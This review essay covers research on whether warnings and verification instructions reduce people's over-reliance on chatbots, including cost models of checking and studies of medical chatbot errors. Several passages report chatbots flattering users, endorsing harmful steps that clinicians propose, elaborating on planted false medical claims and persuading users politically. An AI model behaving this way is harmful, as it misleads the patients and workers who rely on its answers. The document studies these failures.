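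The tag may have less effect in an office. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of each answer, so even those who saw no tag were looking for errors, unlike an employee who just wants a paragraph for a memo. People who saw the tag still missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications, which are closer to a current chatbot's mistakes than obvious ones like the neon green example. The tag also changed what people said about the answers more than what they did with them. They clicked "dislike" more often on false answers, but liked and shared them as much as before. Nahar and colleagues also wonder whether their online participants, many of them educated and comfortable with computers, were unusually good at telling true from false.

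Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, went further than adding a tag and tried to discredit AI as a source. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read an article. Most were given a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written this article, and most of its readers saw a byline naming ChatGPT as the author. Some of them first read a 174-word explanation of why AI produces biased and false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

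The longer passage lowered trust in AI but didn't noticeably lower agreement with the article. ChatGPT's line had no significant effect on either. Spearing and colleagues also calculated that their agreement data were nearly six times as likely if the passage had no effect as if it had one. The figure for ChatGPT's line was about the same. This is better evidence of no effect than the nonsignificant difference Kıyak and colleagues found, which could also come from too little data.

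In a second experiment with 620 people, the researchers had ChatGPT invent experts and statistics for the article and expanded the discrediting passage to 301 words. The passage again reduced trust in AI. Agreement with the article also fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.071), and this time the evidence for no effect was very weak. After the article, a different group read a short correction that said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and gave the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced agreement significantly, but not significantly more than the discrediting passage did. People who read both the passage and the correction agreed with the article's claims about as little as people who had never seen it.

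Spearing and colleagues plausibly suggest that readers who had learned to distrust AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with this article, and that the correction supplied that knowledge. Jim O'Neill's advice to HHS staff to be skeptical of everything similarly gives them little of the knowledge they need to spot specific errors.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label on an AI that agreed with its users too readily. Here too, the labels changed how people saw the AI but didn't make them less susceptible to its advice.

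Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found the reverse. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. Without a warning, people's attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's side. The warnings cut this by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI in general hardly changed.

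This is the largest effect of a general warning in any of these experiments, but it is hard to tell whether the warning made people's reliance more appropriate, because a contested political question may have no right answer. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, and they leave open whether the same message would also make people resist true claims from a chatbot.

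### A review's verdict on warnings

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt but show the "weakest and most mixed effects". Of the 18 studies in their table, three tested a general warning or disclaimer: the law-test experiment by Bo and colleagues and the studies involving medical students and the trickle-down article. The table omits the databases tutor study and the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which both had results that somewhat favor warnings. Including them would have made the evidence look stronger but also more mixed.

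Blanchard and colleagues' summary of the law-test experiment also doesn't quite match the original. They correctly report that all three measures reduced over-reliance in some conditions and mostly failed to improve appropriate reliance, but they omit that the disclaimer did improve appropriate reliance on the law questions. They then present the experiment as the best direct evidence so far that a warning changes people's awareness more easily than their behavior.

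But Bo and colleagues didn't measure awareness. Their closest measure was a question at the end about whether ChatGPT's advice seemed accurate. The disclaimer group's ratings were not significantly lower than the control group's, but the disclaimer group's behavior on the law questions did change. If anything, this is the opposite of what the review describes. The description fits the study by Spearing and colleagues much better, since their readers came to trust AI less but continued to agree with the article.

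After these corrections, the overall conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. Warnings have small effects in most of the experiments, and nobody has found a wording that reliably improves decisions. But the study by Bo and colleagues does not prove that warnings fail.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ so much that any explanation of their results is partly guesswork. One obvious possibility is the wording of the warnings. Kıyak and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues both tested ChatGPT's own statement that it "can make mistakes", and neither found an effect. The disclaimers in the law-test and tutor experiments gave a reason for caution, that the chatbot might not know the user's situation. Nahar and colleagues named the kinds of things that might be wrong, and Orchinik and Rand's warning suggested a possible motive for the chatbot. Perhaps "can make mistakes" is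 too vague to act on. But it is also the warning chatbot users have seen most often, so familiarity could explain its failure instead.

It isn't clear that longer warnings work better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line warning with a series of cards that described particular risks of language models, using example conversations about health. Participants who were shown the cards had to spend at least five seconds on each and say how important it seemed. Among 500 people, those who saw the cards trusted chatbots less for health information (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13) but were no more confident about when to use one (3.85 compared with 3.97). The study didn't measure reliance, so it is unknown whether the cards would make people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

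Prior trust could matter as Kıyak and colleagues propose, since a medical student probably learns less from a warning than a newcomer does. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who knew less about language models initially trusted them more, and the cards lowered their trust the most. But the database students were also distrustful, and the reminders may still have helped them.

Placement doesn't fully explain whether a warning works. Orchinik and Rand put their warning before the conversation, and it worked. Spearing and colleagues put their discrediting passage before the article, and it changed people's opinion of AI but not clearly their opinion of the article. The time between the warning and the answer may matter more than their order. In each of these experiments, people read both in the same sitting, whereas staff would have to remember a warning emailed in September for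 much longer. Even reading both in one sitting doesn't guarantee that people remember the warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested messages shown before a chat, 98% of participants later recalled a label saying that they were talking to an AI, but only 79% recalled a disclosure that the chatbot meant to persuade them.

Some experiments require people to give their own answer first. This gives them a position to defend, which may limit the effect of a warning, and could partly explain why so few medical students switched. But the law-test and tutor experiments also required a first answer, and they produced two of the more favorable results. Nahar and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues did not require one, and their results differed from each other.

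The results line up better with whether people could judge the answer from the material provided or their own knowledge, though none of the researchers varied this on purpose. The law questions contained the information needed, and the warning seemed to help. The tutor's students had attended the course, and most people know roughly what color things are. But the hidden beans, the evenly balanced diagnoses and the economics article gave even a suspicious reader little basis for judging the answer, and there warnings did little or nothing until Spearing and colleagues supplied the missing facts. This pattern was found afterward in a handful of experiments, and the political conversations don't fit it easily. It would be worth testing directly by giving people the same warning with questions they can and can't judge for themselves.

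If the pattern holds, warnings may be of little help with much of what people ask chatbots at work. A procurement officer, for example, can't work out a spending threshold by thinking harder about the chatbot's answer. A warning can help him only if it prompts him to check the regulation, and these experiments either prevented that kind of checking or didn't record it.

### Repetition

Someone who asks ChatGPT 20 questions every working day has its warning on the screen for about 5,000 answers a year. If 95% of those answers are right, 4,750 of the warnings are false alarms. Participants in the experiments saw far fewer warnings. Spearing and colleagues showed ChatGPT's warning once, Kıyak and colleagues showed it three times, and participants in the law-test experiment saw the disclaimer with four pieces of advice. Nahar and colleagues showed their tag 18 times, but most participants finished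 in about 15 minutes.

Bo and colleagues warn that the effect of their disclaimer may not last, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue when it happens with patient monitors. People also get used to computer security warnings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulation by chatbots, cites *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a 2016 work by Anderson, Vance and colleagues on why the brain habituates to these warnings.

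People probably stop noticing a warning under a chat window sooner than they stop noticing most alarms. A hospital monitor makes a noise, and many security warnings interrupt users until they click something, but ChatGPT's warning does neither. Users also can't easily tell when they were wrong to ignore it, because a false answer looks like a correct one until someone checks it.

There seems to be no direct evidence on repeated chatbot warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers with 52 participants, lists habituation among the questions for future experiments. The nearest evidence comes from research on repeated chatbot use that doesn't mention warnings. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to a chatbot for five days and became more willing to accept its suggestions and act on them. Those whose chatbot drew on summaries of their earlier conversations were also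 slightly more inclined to accept plausible suggestions than those with an ordinary one. So as a warning becomes easier to overlook, users may also be growing more comfortable with the chatbot.

Participants in these experiments may already have been used to warnings. About 70% of those in the law-test experiment used chatbots at least once a month, so many in the control group had presumably seen such warnings before. The comparison therefore measures the effect of one more warning, which could be much smaller than the effect of the first. People may even recall such a message when they haven't been shown one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label later reported seeing one.

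Bo and colleagues suggest that varying the wording of warnings would make them harder to tune out. The databases tutor's reminders varied in this way because it wrote them afresh as part of its replies. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) advises companies against repeating a vague warning with every answer. Bo and colleagues also propose showing a disclaimer only when error rates are particularly high. Users would then see it less often and have more reason to take it seriously, provided that the company knows which answers are especially likely to be wrong.

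## Whether people check, and when it is worth their time

In most of the experiments on warnings, participants could not check an answer against another source, or nobody recorded whether they did. Survey researchers have asked people directly whether they check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, researchers at Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces American public-service campaigns, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check its output. Of the 890 people who gave a usable reply, 75% said they check at least some of the time.

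That figure covers very different habits. Some people check grammar or tone, or whether the chatbot understood the request. Eleven percent said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which won't catch a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject. Only 25% described comparing an answer with another source, as Jim O'Neill asked HHS staff to do. The question was open-ended, so others may do this without having mentioned it. One respondent's employer required checks of every response, but the respondent described checking only some: "I will use another tool to check the responses that seem suspect".

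People who don't check gave sensible reasons. Some use chatbots only for entertainment or other things that hardly matter. Others trust the answers, and a few said they had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. Several said that checking defeats the purpose: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". According to the Google and Ad Council researchers, knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information in their jobs) in a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues reported checking cited or independent sources, but said that barriers such as a lack of time limited how critically they could think at work.

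The Google and Ad Council survey also asked respondents to mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. Helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by four to one for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Respondents also liked "Double-check for accuracy". People seem to prefer being given a task to being reminded of something they already know, though liking a phrase doesn't mean they will follow it. Some wanted more guidance, and one wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check".

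### What people do with the answers

Users question answers less often in chat logs than the survey would suggest. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. The answers came from a collection of publicly shared conversations and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 cases the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 28.7% of these the user visibly questioned it by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing the answer.

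Much of the questioning occurred in a small number of conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). That may be because people often discover errors in technical advice when they try it, such as when a program fails to run, whereas a false sentence in a memo can go unnoticed.

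Users also had little to check the answers against. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written-out web address, although 31.9% appeared to refer to research, experts or some other authority (a small audit suggests that about 21% is more realistic). Users may have seen sources more often than the 1.33% figure implies, because the saved records don't preserve every source that a chatbot displayed.

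These logs also provide some rare evidence on instructions to verify in ordinary use. When an answer suggested checking or seeking confirmation, users were 1.23 times as likely to ask for support and 1.24 times as likely to dispute the answer, relative to accepting it. When an answer included a disclaimer, the ratios were 1.47 and 1.67. If users question other answers at about the average rate, roughly 29%, they would question about 33% of answers that suggest verifying and between 37% and 40% of answers with a disclaimer.

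This can't all be credited to the wording. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic, the chatbot and the length of the answer, among other things, but a chatbot may be more likely to add a disclaimer when its answer is shaky or the subject is sensitive. Refusals had even higher ratios, 1.83 and 2.09, but that doesn't make refusing to answer a good way to promote verification. Users may push back when an answer disappoints them.

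The researchers also can't tell from the logs how many people verified anything. An employee who opens the regulation in another tab, finds that the chatbot was right and moves on looks the same as one who believed it immediately. The data exclude anyone who closed the window after getting an answer, because the researchers needed a follow-up message. A user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although she has consulted only the chatbot. The 28.7% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of answers that people compared with another source.

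Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source they liked, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited in other tabs. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so nearly three-quarters of the participants kept to one habit throughout the experiment.

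People were not detectably more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to consult ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they weren't good at judging which questions were hard. People who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to send the chatbot another message. Yazan and colleagues conclude that prior trust drives the decision to verify, but they measured trust after the questions. By then, some people had looked up the answers and found several errors in the chatbot's, which could well have lowered their trust and may explain part of the relationship.

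In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) found no such relationship between trust and checking. In a survey of 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between this answer and trust was 0.01 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae proposes that frequent users may check out of habit, whatever they think of the chatbot. But the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and "double-check" could mean anything from rereading the answer to finding the original document. The browser records are better evidence of what people do, though the direction of cause remains uncertain.

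In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates shown to recognize themselves in a mirror, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous. A participant who doubted the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" and searched the web could easily find a page that agreed with it. Search results are probably less misleading for most facts that an office worker needs to look up.

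The researchers measured chatbot literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms related to AI and chatbots. People with higher scores were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, though they weren't detectably more likely to check. They may have been better at judging what they found. People who consulted other AI tools were also more accurate overall, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The overall difference may therefore reflect who uses other AI tools rather than a benefit of using them.

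### Asking the same chatbot again

People who doubt a chatbot's answer don't always check another source. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of the 77 people whose chatbot gave them planted falsehoods. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine. The summary of a 700-word article could contain up to 11 false details, and the travel advice for Copenhagen up to 20. The researchers measured over-reliance on these two tasks by how many false details remained in the finished work. For a quiz that involved ranking survival gear, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot.

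In the travel task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. Those who relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. In the article and travel tasks, people who read the assignment carefully at the start tended to over-rely less. One participant who over-relied gave the chatbot's summary a "rough review" and judged it "basically consistent with the article". This was a partial check, made with the original text available, but a rough review can easily miss that the chatbot has changed "particulates" to "cells".

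Nine participants questioned the chatbot's advice on the quiz but ended up accepting it. They paused, then wrote and rewrote a question to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?". One explained, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me". Their doubts were justified, but they raised them with the same chatbot that had made the error and had been instructed to defend it. An ordinary chatbot might have backed down, though it might also have backed down when it was right.

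Participants in the other two studies also went back to the chatbot. Biswas and Lin's category of checking consists of questions to the chatbot, and the trusting participants in the browser experiment preferred messaging the chatbot to leaving it. If an instruction named the document to open, people at least couldn't comply with it by asking the chatbot.

Nine participants is a small sample, and the researchers had to interpret the patterns themselves after a program grouped similar sequences of clicks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a deadline can produce the same behavior as excessive trust. A participant who is running out of time may paste a paragraph that she would otherwise have checked.

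### What a check is worth

Not checking can be a reasonable decision. The following model is only an illustration, but it makes the trade clear. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss that finding it avoids, and *C* the cost of the check, then a check pays on average when

$$p \times d \times L > C.$$

Suppose a check takes four minutes and finds half of the errors, and each error it finds saves three hours of rework. If 2% of answers are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 180 = 1.8 minutes but takes four, so an employee who checks every answer wastes time. If 10% are wrong, the same check saves an average of nine minutes and is well worth doing. The break-even error rate is 4/(0.5 × 180), or about 4.4%.

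| | Average saving | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of answers wrong | 1.8 min | 4 min | 2.2 min lost |
| 10% wrong | 9 min | 4 min | 5 min gained |
| 2% wrong, but a link shortens the check to one minute | 1.8 min | 1 min | 0.8 min gained |
| 10% wrong, but the employee bears a tenth of the loss | 0.9 min for the employee | 4 min | 3.1 min lost for the employee |

A general warning changes what the reader believes about *p* but none of the four quantities themselves. That is useful if she believes 1% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 10%, because she would otherwise skip checks that are worth her time. If the true figure is 2%, a warning that persuades her to check everything leaves her 2.2 minutes worse off per answer. The people in the survey who called checking an extra step may have done this arithmetic roughly and got it right for the questions they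 ask.

A link mainly reduces *C*. It may also increase *d* if it leads straight to the supporting sentence, or reduce *d* if the reader sees a reputable address and checks no further. In the table, shortening the check to one minute makes it worthwhile even at the lower error rate, which a warning cannot do.

Employees feel more of the loss *L* when they are personally responsible for the work. One survey respondent, asked about checking, answered, "Always as I am responsible for the results." Others mentioned clients, or looking stupid in front of colleagues. When the Canadian judge made a lawyer pay costs for citing invented cases, that also shifted part of the loss to the person who could have looked up the cases.

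Often, though, the loss falls on someone else. If an employee sends out a wrong figure, a colleague in another department may spend the three hours repairing the damage, or a member of the public may lose a payment and never learn why. At a 10% error rate, a four-minute check is worth the employee's own time only if she bears at least 44% of the loss (4/9). Below that, the check still saves five minutes on average across everyone affected, but it takes her more time than it saves her. Many people check anyway because they care about their work. This is harder when their employer counts finished tasks but not errors, and if they are told to check but given no time for it, they have to find the time themselves.

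*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use the same AI draft for a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors for someone else to find. A manager who measured only time would prefer the second analyst.

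Selective checking is also a better use of time when errors are concentrated in recognizable kinds of answers. Suppose two of 100 answers are wrong, and both are among the 20 that contain a figure or a citation. Checking all 100 takes 400 minutes and saves 180 on average, while checking only those 20 takes 80 minutes and saves the same amount. This is a good reason to tell staff which kinds of answers tend to be wrong, if that is known.

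Usually nobody knows the exact error rate, because it depends on the task and changes with each new model. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that a chatbot errs on fewer than 0.85% of tasks of a given kind, someone would have to check 352 answers in a row without finding an error. Even when a check takes more time than it is expected to save, doing one now and then can be worthwhile because it helps people estimate the error rate. The simple model leaves out this benefit. It also assumes that a check never makes anyone reject a right answer, and it measures all harm in minutes of rework, which is hard to defend when the mistake concerns someone's medicine.

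### How long to look

In practice people can also choose how thoroughly to check. Lijo models this with an equation from the theory of searching for hidden objects. A reader who spends *V* minutes checking an answer that contains an error will notice the error with probability

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa},$$

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. The first minutes of checking find the most. If four minutes find half of the errors, as in the example above, κ is about 5.8 minutes.

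Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. The expected saving is the chance that the answer still hides an error, times the chance of finding it in that minute (about 1/κ), times the 180 minutes that finding it saves. An employee who follows this rule stops when the chance of a hidden error has fallen to κ/180, or 3.2%, whatever it was at the start. With a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, she checks each answer for 6.6 minutes and finds 68% of the errors. With one that is wrong 5% of the time, she checks for 2.6 minutes and finds 36%. In both cases, 3.2 false answers in every 100 get past her. At 2%, she doesn't check at all, and two in 100 get past her. Lijo concludes that, within the range where checking is worthwhile, a better model reduces the time she spends but not the number of errors she misses.

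That employee knows the error rate, but Lijo also calculates what happens when a worker misjudges it. In this example, a missed error wastes ten hours, a caught error wastes ten minutes, and κ is five minutes. A worker who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10% saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but loses 33.5 minutes per task overall once the missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks the tool errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes. When the stakes are this high, overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it, which is one argument for warnings.

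The model fits machines reasonably well. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs drafted by another AI, each containing nine figures, and told it the drafter's error rate. When the stated rate was ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. The test used a single AI model with the costs spelled out in its instructions, so it is weak evidence of what a tired employee would do.

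### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The employee in Lijo's model catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer because she correctly decides to spend less time looking. People who are looking as carefully as they can also seem to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *The message matters*, a paper on software that marks possible cancers, cites ten laboratory studies of it. The effect matters in jobs such as airport screening and radiology. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

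*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a test in a working clinic. The researchers slipped cases into the ordinary workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Six of them also read cases in a laboratory session where cancers were common. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in the clinic than those six did in the laboratory. Reading for a study differs from reading for patients in other ways, but the result agrees with the laboratory experiments, in which the researchers could keep everything else constant.

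Part of the explanation may be that people demand stronger evidence for something they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who sorted images missed fewer targets as targets became more common, but they also raised more false alarms, because they had become readier to call a doubtful image a target. In one experiment, where 10% of the images contained targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's judgments made this worse, because when each person misses most targets, the majority will usually miss them too.

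Something similar could happen to an employee who has checked 50 of a chatbot's answers and found them all correct. If the 51st doesn't quite match the regulation, she may assume she has misread the regulation. Comparing a paragraph with its source differs from searching an X-ray, though, so the effect could be stronger or weaker for text.

The most direct evidence on people working with AI comes from a hiring experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI predictions that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and got better at working with the AI over time. The Innovation Growth Lab, which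 lists the trial, adds that experienced recruiters drove these effects. This may be because novices have less judgment of their own to hold back when the AI seems reliable.

Recruiters with the better tool made worse decisions overall, in addition to catching a smaller share of errors. But the tool gave recommendations about candidates and was not a chatbot, and the recruiters' effort may have depended on what they were told to expect of it. No published experiment seems to vary how often a chatbot is wrong and record how often people check it against other sources.

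Even catching an AI in an obvious mistake may not make people more alert for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed AI agents' work, which sometimes contained silent defects that no automatic test or comment pointed out. Participants caught 39% of these defects before encountering a visible failure and 40% afterward. They caught 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, which could be a brief period of alertness or chance. The tasks also differed in difficulty and came in different orders, which makes the comparison less reliable.

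*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. Assessing each legal requirement separately may have helped, since a reviewer with a specific question and the case file knows where to look. An employee checking a chatbot's two-page memo first has to decide which sentences to check.

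Catching a smaller share of a chatbot's errors doesn't necessarily leave more errors in the finished work. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and staff who used to catch half of its false answers now catch only a quarter. The number that get through still falls, from five in every 100 answers to 1.5. But if the staff used to catch nine in ten false answers and now catch a quarter, the number that get through rises slightly, from one in 100 to 1.5.

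## Errors in health answers and who catches them

A wrong answer about someone's medicine can do far more harm than a mistake that takes a few hours to fix, so health answers are worth more checking time than most office tasks. How much more depends partly on how often chatbots get health questions wrong, and published error rates vary widely with the questions and the graders. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automated grading of medical answers, cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions unsafe.

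*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. A model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a needed one, and the error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

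By June 2026, Wu and colleagues had tested 20 recent language models and four AI tools built for clinicians. Following the recommendations as if they were complete could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which search medical literature and guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates. The researchers also calculated that a doctor doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. So a warning that only discourages people from using a chatbot may not make them safer, especially if they can't easily see a specialist.

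More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An instruction to verify is poorly suited to catching these, because people check what is on the page. A nurse can compare a dose with the package leaflet, but nothing in the answer tells her that the chatbot left out a blood test. She could confirm every statement and still miss the most dangerous error. To find it, she would have to look up or work out what a complete answer contains, which is nearly the same work she had asked the chatbot to do.

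The omission figure is probably somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model's answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder.

The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). It had a list of rated actions to match each answer against, which probably helped a lot. *No-Harm-Jury* cites another study in which agreement was only about 0.04 when language models judged answers on absolute scores. A percentage of "unsafe" answers is hard to interpret without knowing who graded the answers and what standard they used.

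One good answer is also weak evidence that the next will be good. Every model did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an unrelated item in the patient's medical history.

### False premises from the user

In those tests the questions were sound and the errors came from the models, but sometimes the error starts in the question. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how 21 models responded when a clinician's message proposed a harmful next step. GPT-5, on its "High" setting, repeated as recommendations 59.3% of the steps that could cause mild harm, 37.7% of those that could cause severe harm and 25.9% of those that could kill the patient. Most of the models repeated steps less often as the potential harm rose.

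In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The six models they tested elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

These rates measure what happens once a user has made a particular kind of mistake. They don't estimate how often chatbots give false health information in ordinary use, because every case deliberately included such a mistake. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, put simple drug-safety questions to five models and reached a similar conclusion. Danielle Bitterman, the study's corresponding author, says in Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* that general-purpose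 models "tend to prioritize helpfulness over critical thinking".

A person who supplies a false premise has little reason to suspect an answer that accepts it, because the answer agrees with what she already believed. The two-stage experiments on warnings don't cover this situation, because the person and the chatbot make the same mistake.

Asking again in a new conversation would expose some of these errors. For 10 of the 21 models that received harmful suggestions from clinicians, no potentially fatal step recurred consistently over repeated runs, so discarding any step that appeared in only a minority of runs would have removed them all. For the other 11 models, at least one such step appeared often enough to remain, and a user who got it several times in a row might trust it more.

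### Planted misinformation

False claims can also reach a model through documents that someone else wrote. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested nine models in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They added fabricated recommendations to real hospital discharge summaries, one in each, and also tested the models on health myths from Reddit and 300 invented clinical scenarios. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

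*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the same study, reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. The researchers planted the claims themselves, so the results don't show how often real records contain such claims.

A reader can follow the instructions to verify and still miss a false claim planted in the source. If an HHS employee has ChatGPT summarize the discharge note and then opens the original, as O'Neill advised, she will find the line about cold milk there too. This confirms that the summary is faithful, but the advice is still bad. To catch the error, she needs an independent source, such as a treatment guideline, and a reason to consult it.

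### Warning the model instead of the reader

Omar and colleagues also tested whether adding a caution to the prompt would reduce these errors. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as one line reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate. With the caution, the six models elaborated on invented details 44% of the time on average, down from 66%. For GPT-4o, the best performer, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, made no significant difference.

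Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said this cut the errors "nearly in half". That slightly overstates the drop for the six models together, whose errors fell by a third, and understates it for GPT-4o.

The one-line warning in this experiment was addressed to the model, and no readers took part, so the result does not show that warning readers works. In the experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, ChatGPT's own one-line warning to readers did not change medical students' diagnoses.

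Warning the model probably works differently from warning the reader. A model processes the warning with every question, whereas a person stops noticing a line she has seen many times. A model's training text also covers a great deal of medicine, so a reminder that the question may be wrong can prompt it to treat an unfamiliar disease as unknown. A patient who gets the same reminder still has to look up whether the disease exists. Warning the model also makes wrong answers less likely, which warning the reader cannot do.

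The model's caution concerned false details in the question, so it may not reduce the omissions that made up most of the severe errors in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Every case also contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. A hospital would also want to know how often the caution makes a model doubt a rare disease that is real. Counting only how often people reject bad advice has the same problem, because it leaves out how often they reject good advice.

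*LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, a later and much larger study from Mount Sinai, tested a different reminder. Researchers gave 20 models clinical dilemmas in which someone asked for something unsafe. Some versions applied social pressure modeled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, such as invoking authority or promising that someone else would take responsibility. These two kinds of pressure produced the most harmful choices. Over about 10 million responses, a brief cue to "verify or escalate if unsafe" reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

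*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. The cases were multiple-choice, and Nordqvist states that the results do not estimate the risk in working hospitals. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, all ten responses fell into the same category in only 80.4% of sets, and some of the other sets included both safe and harmful choices.

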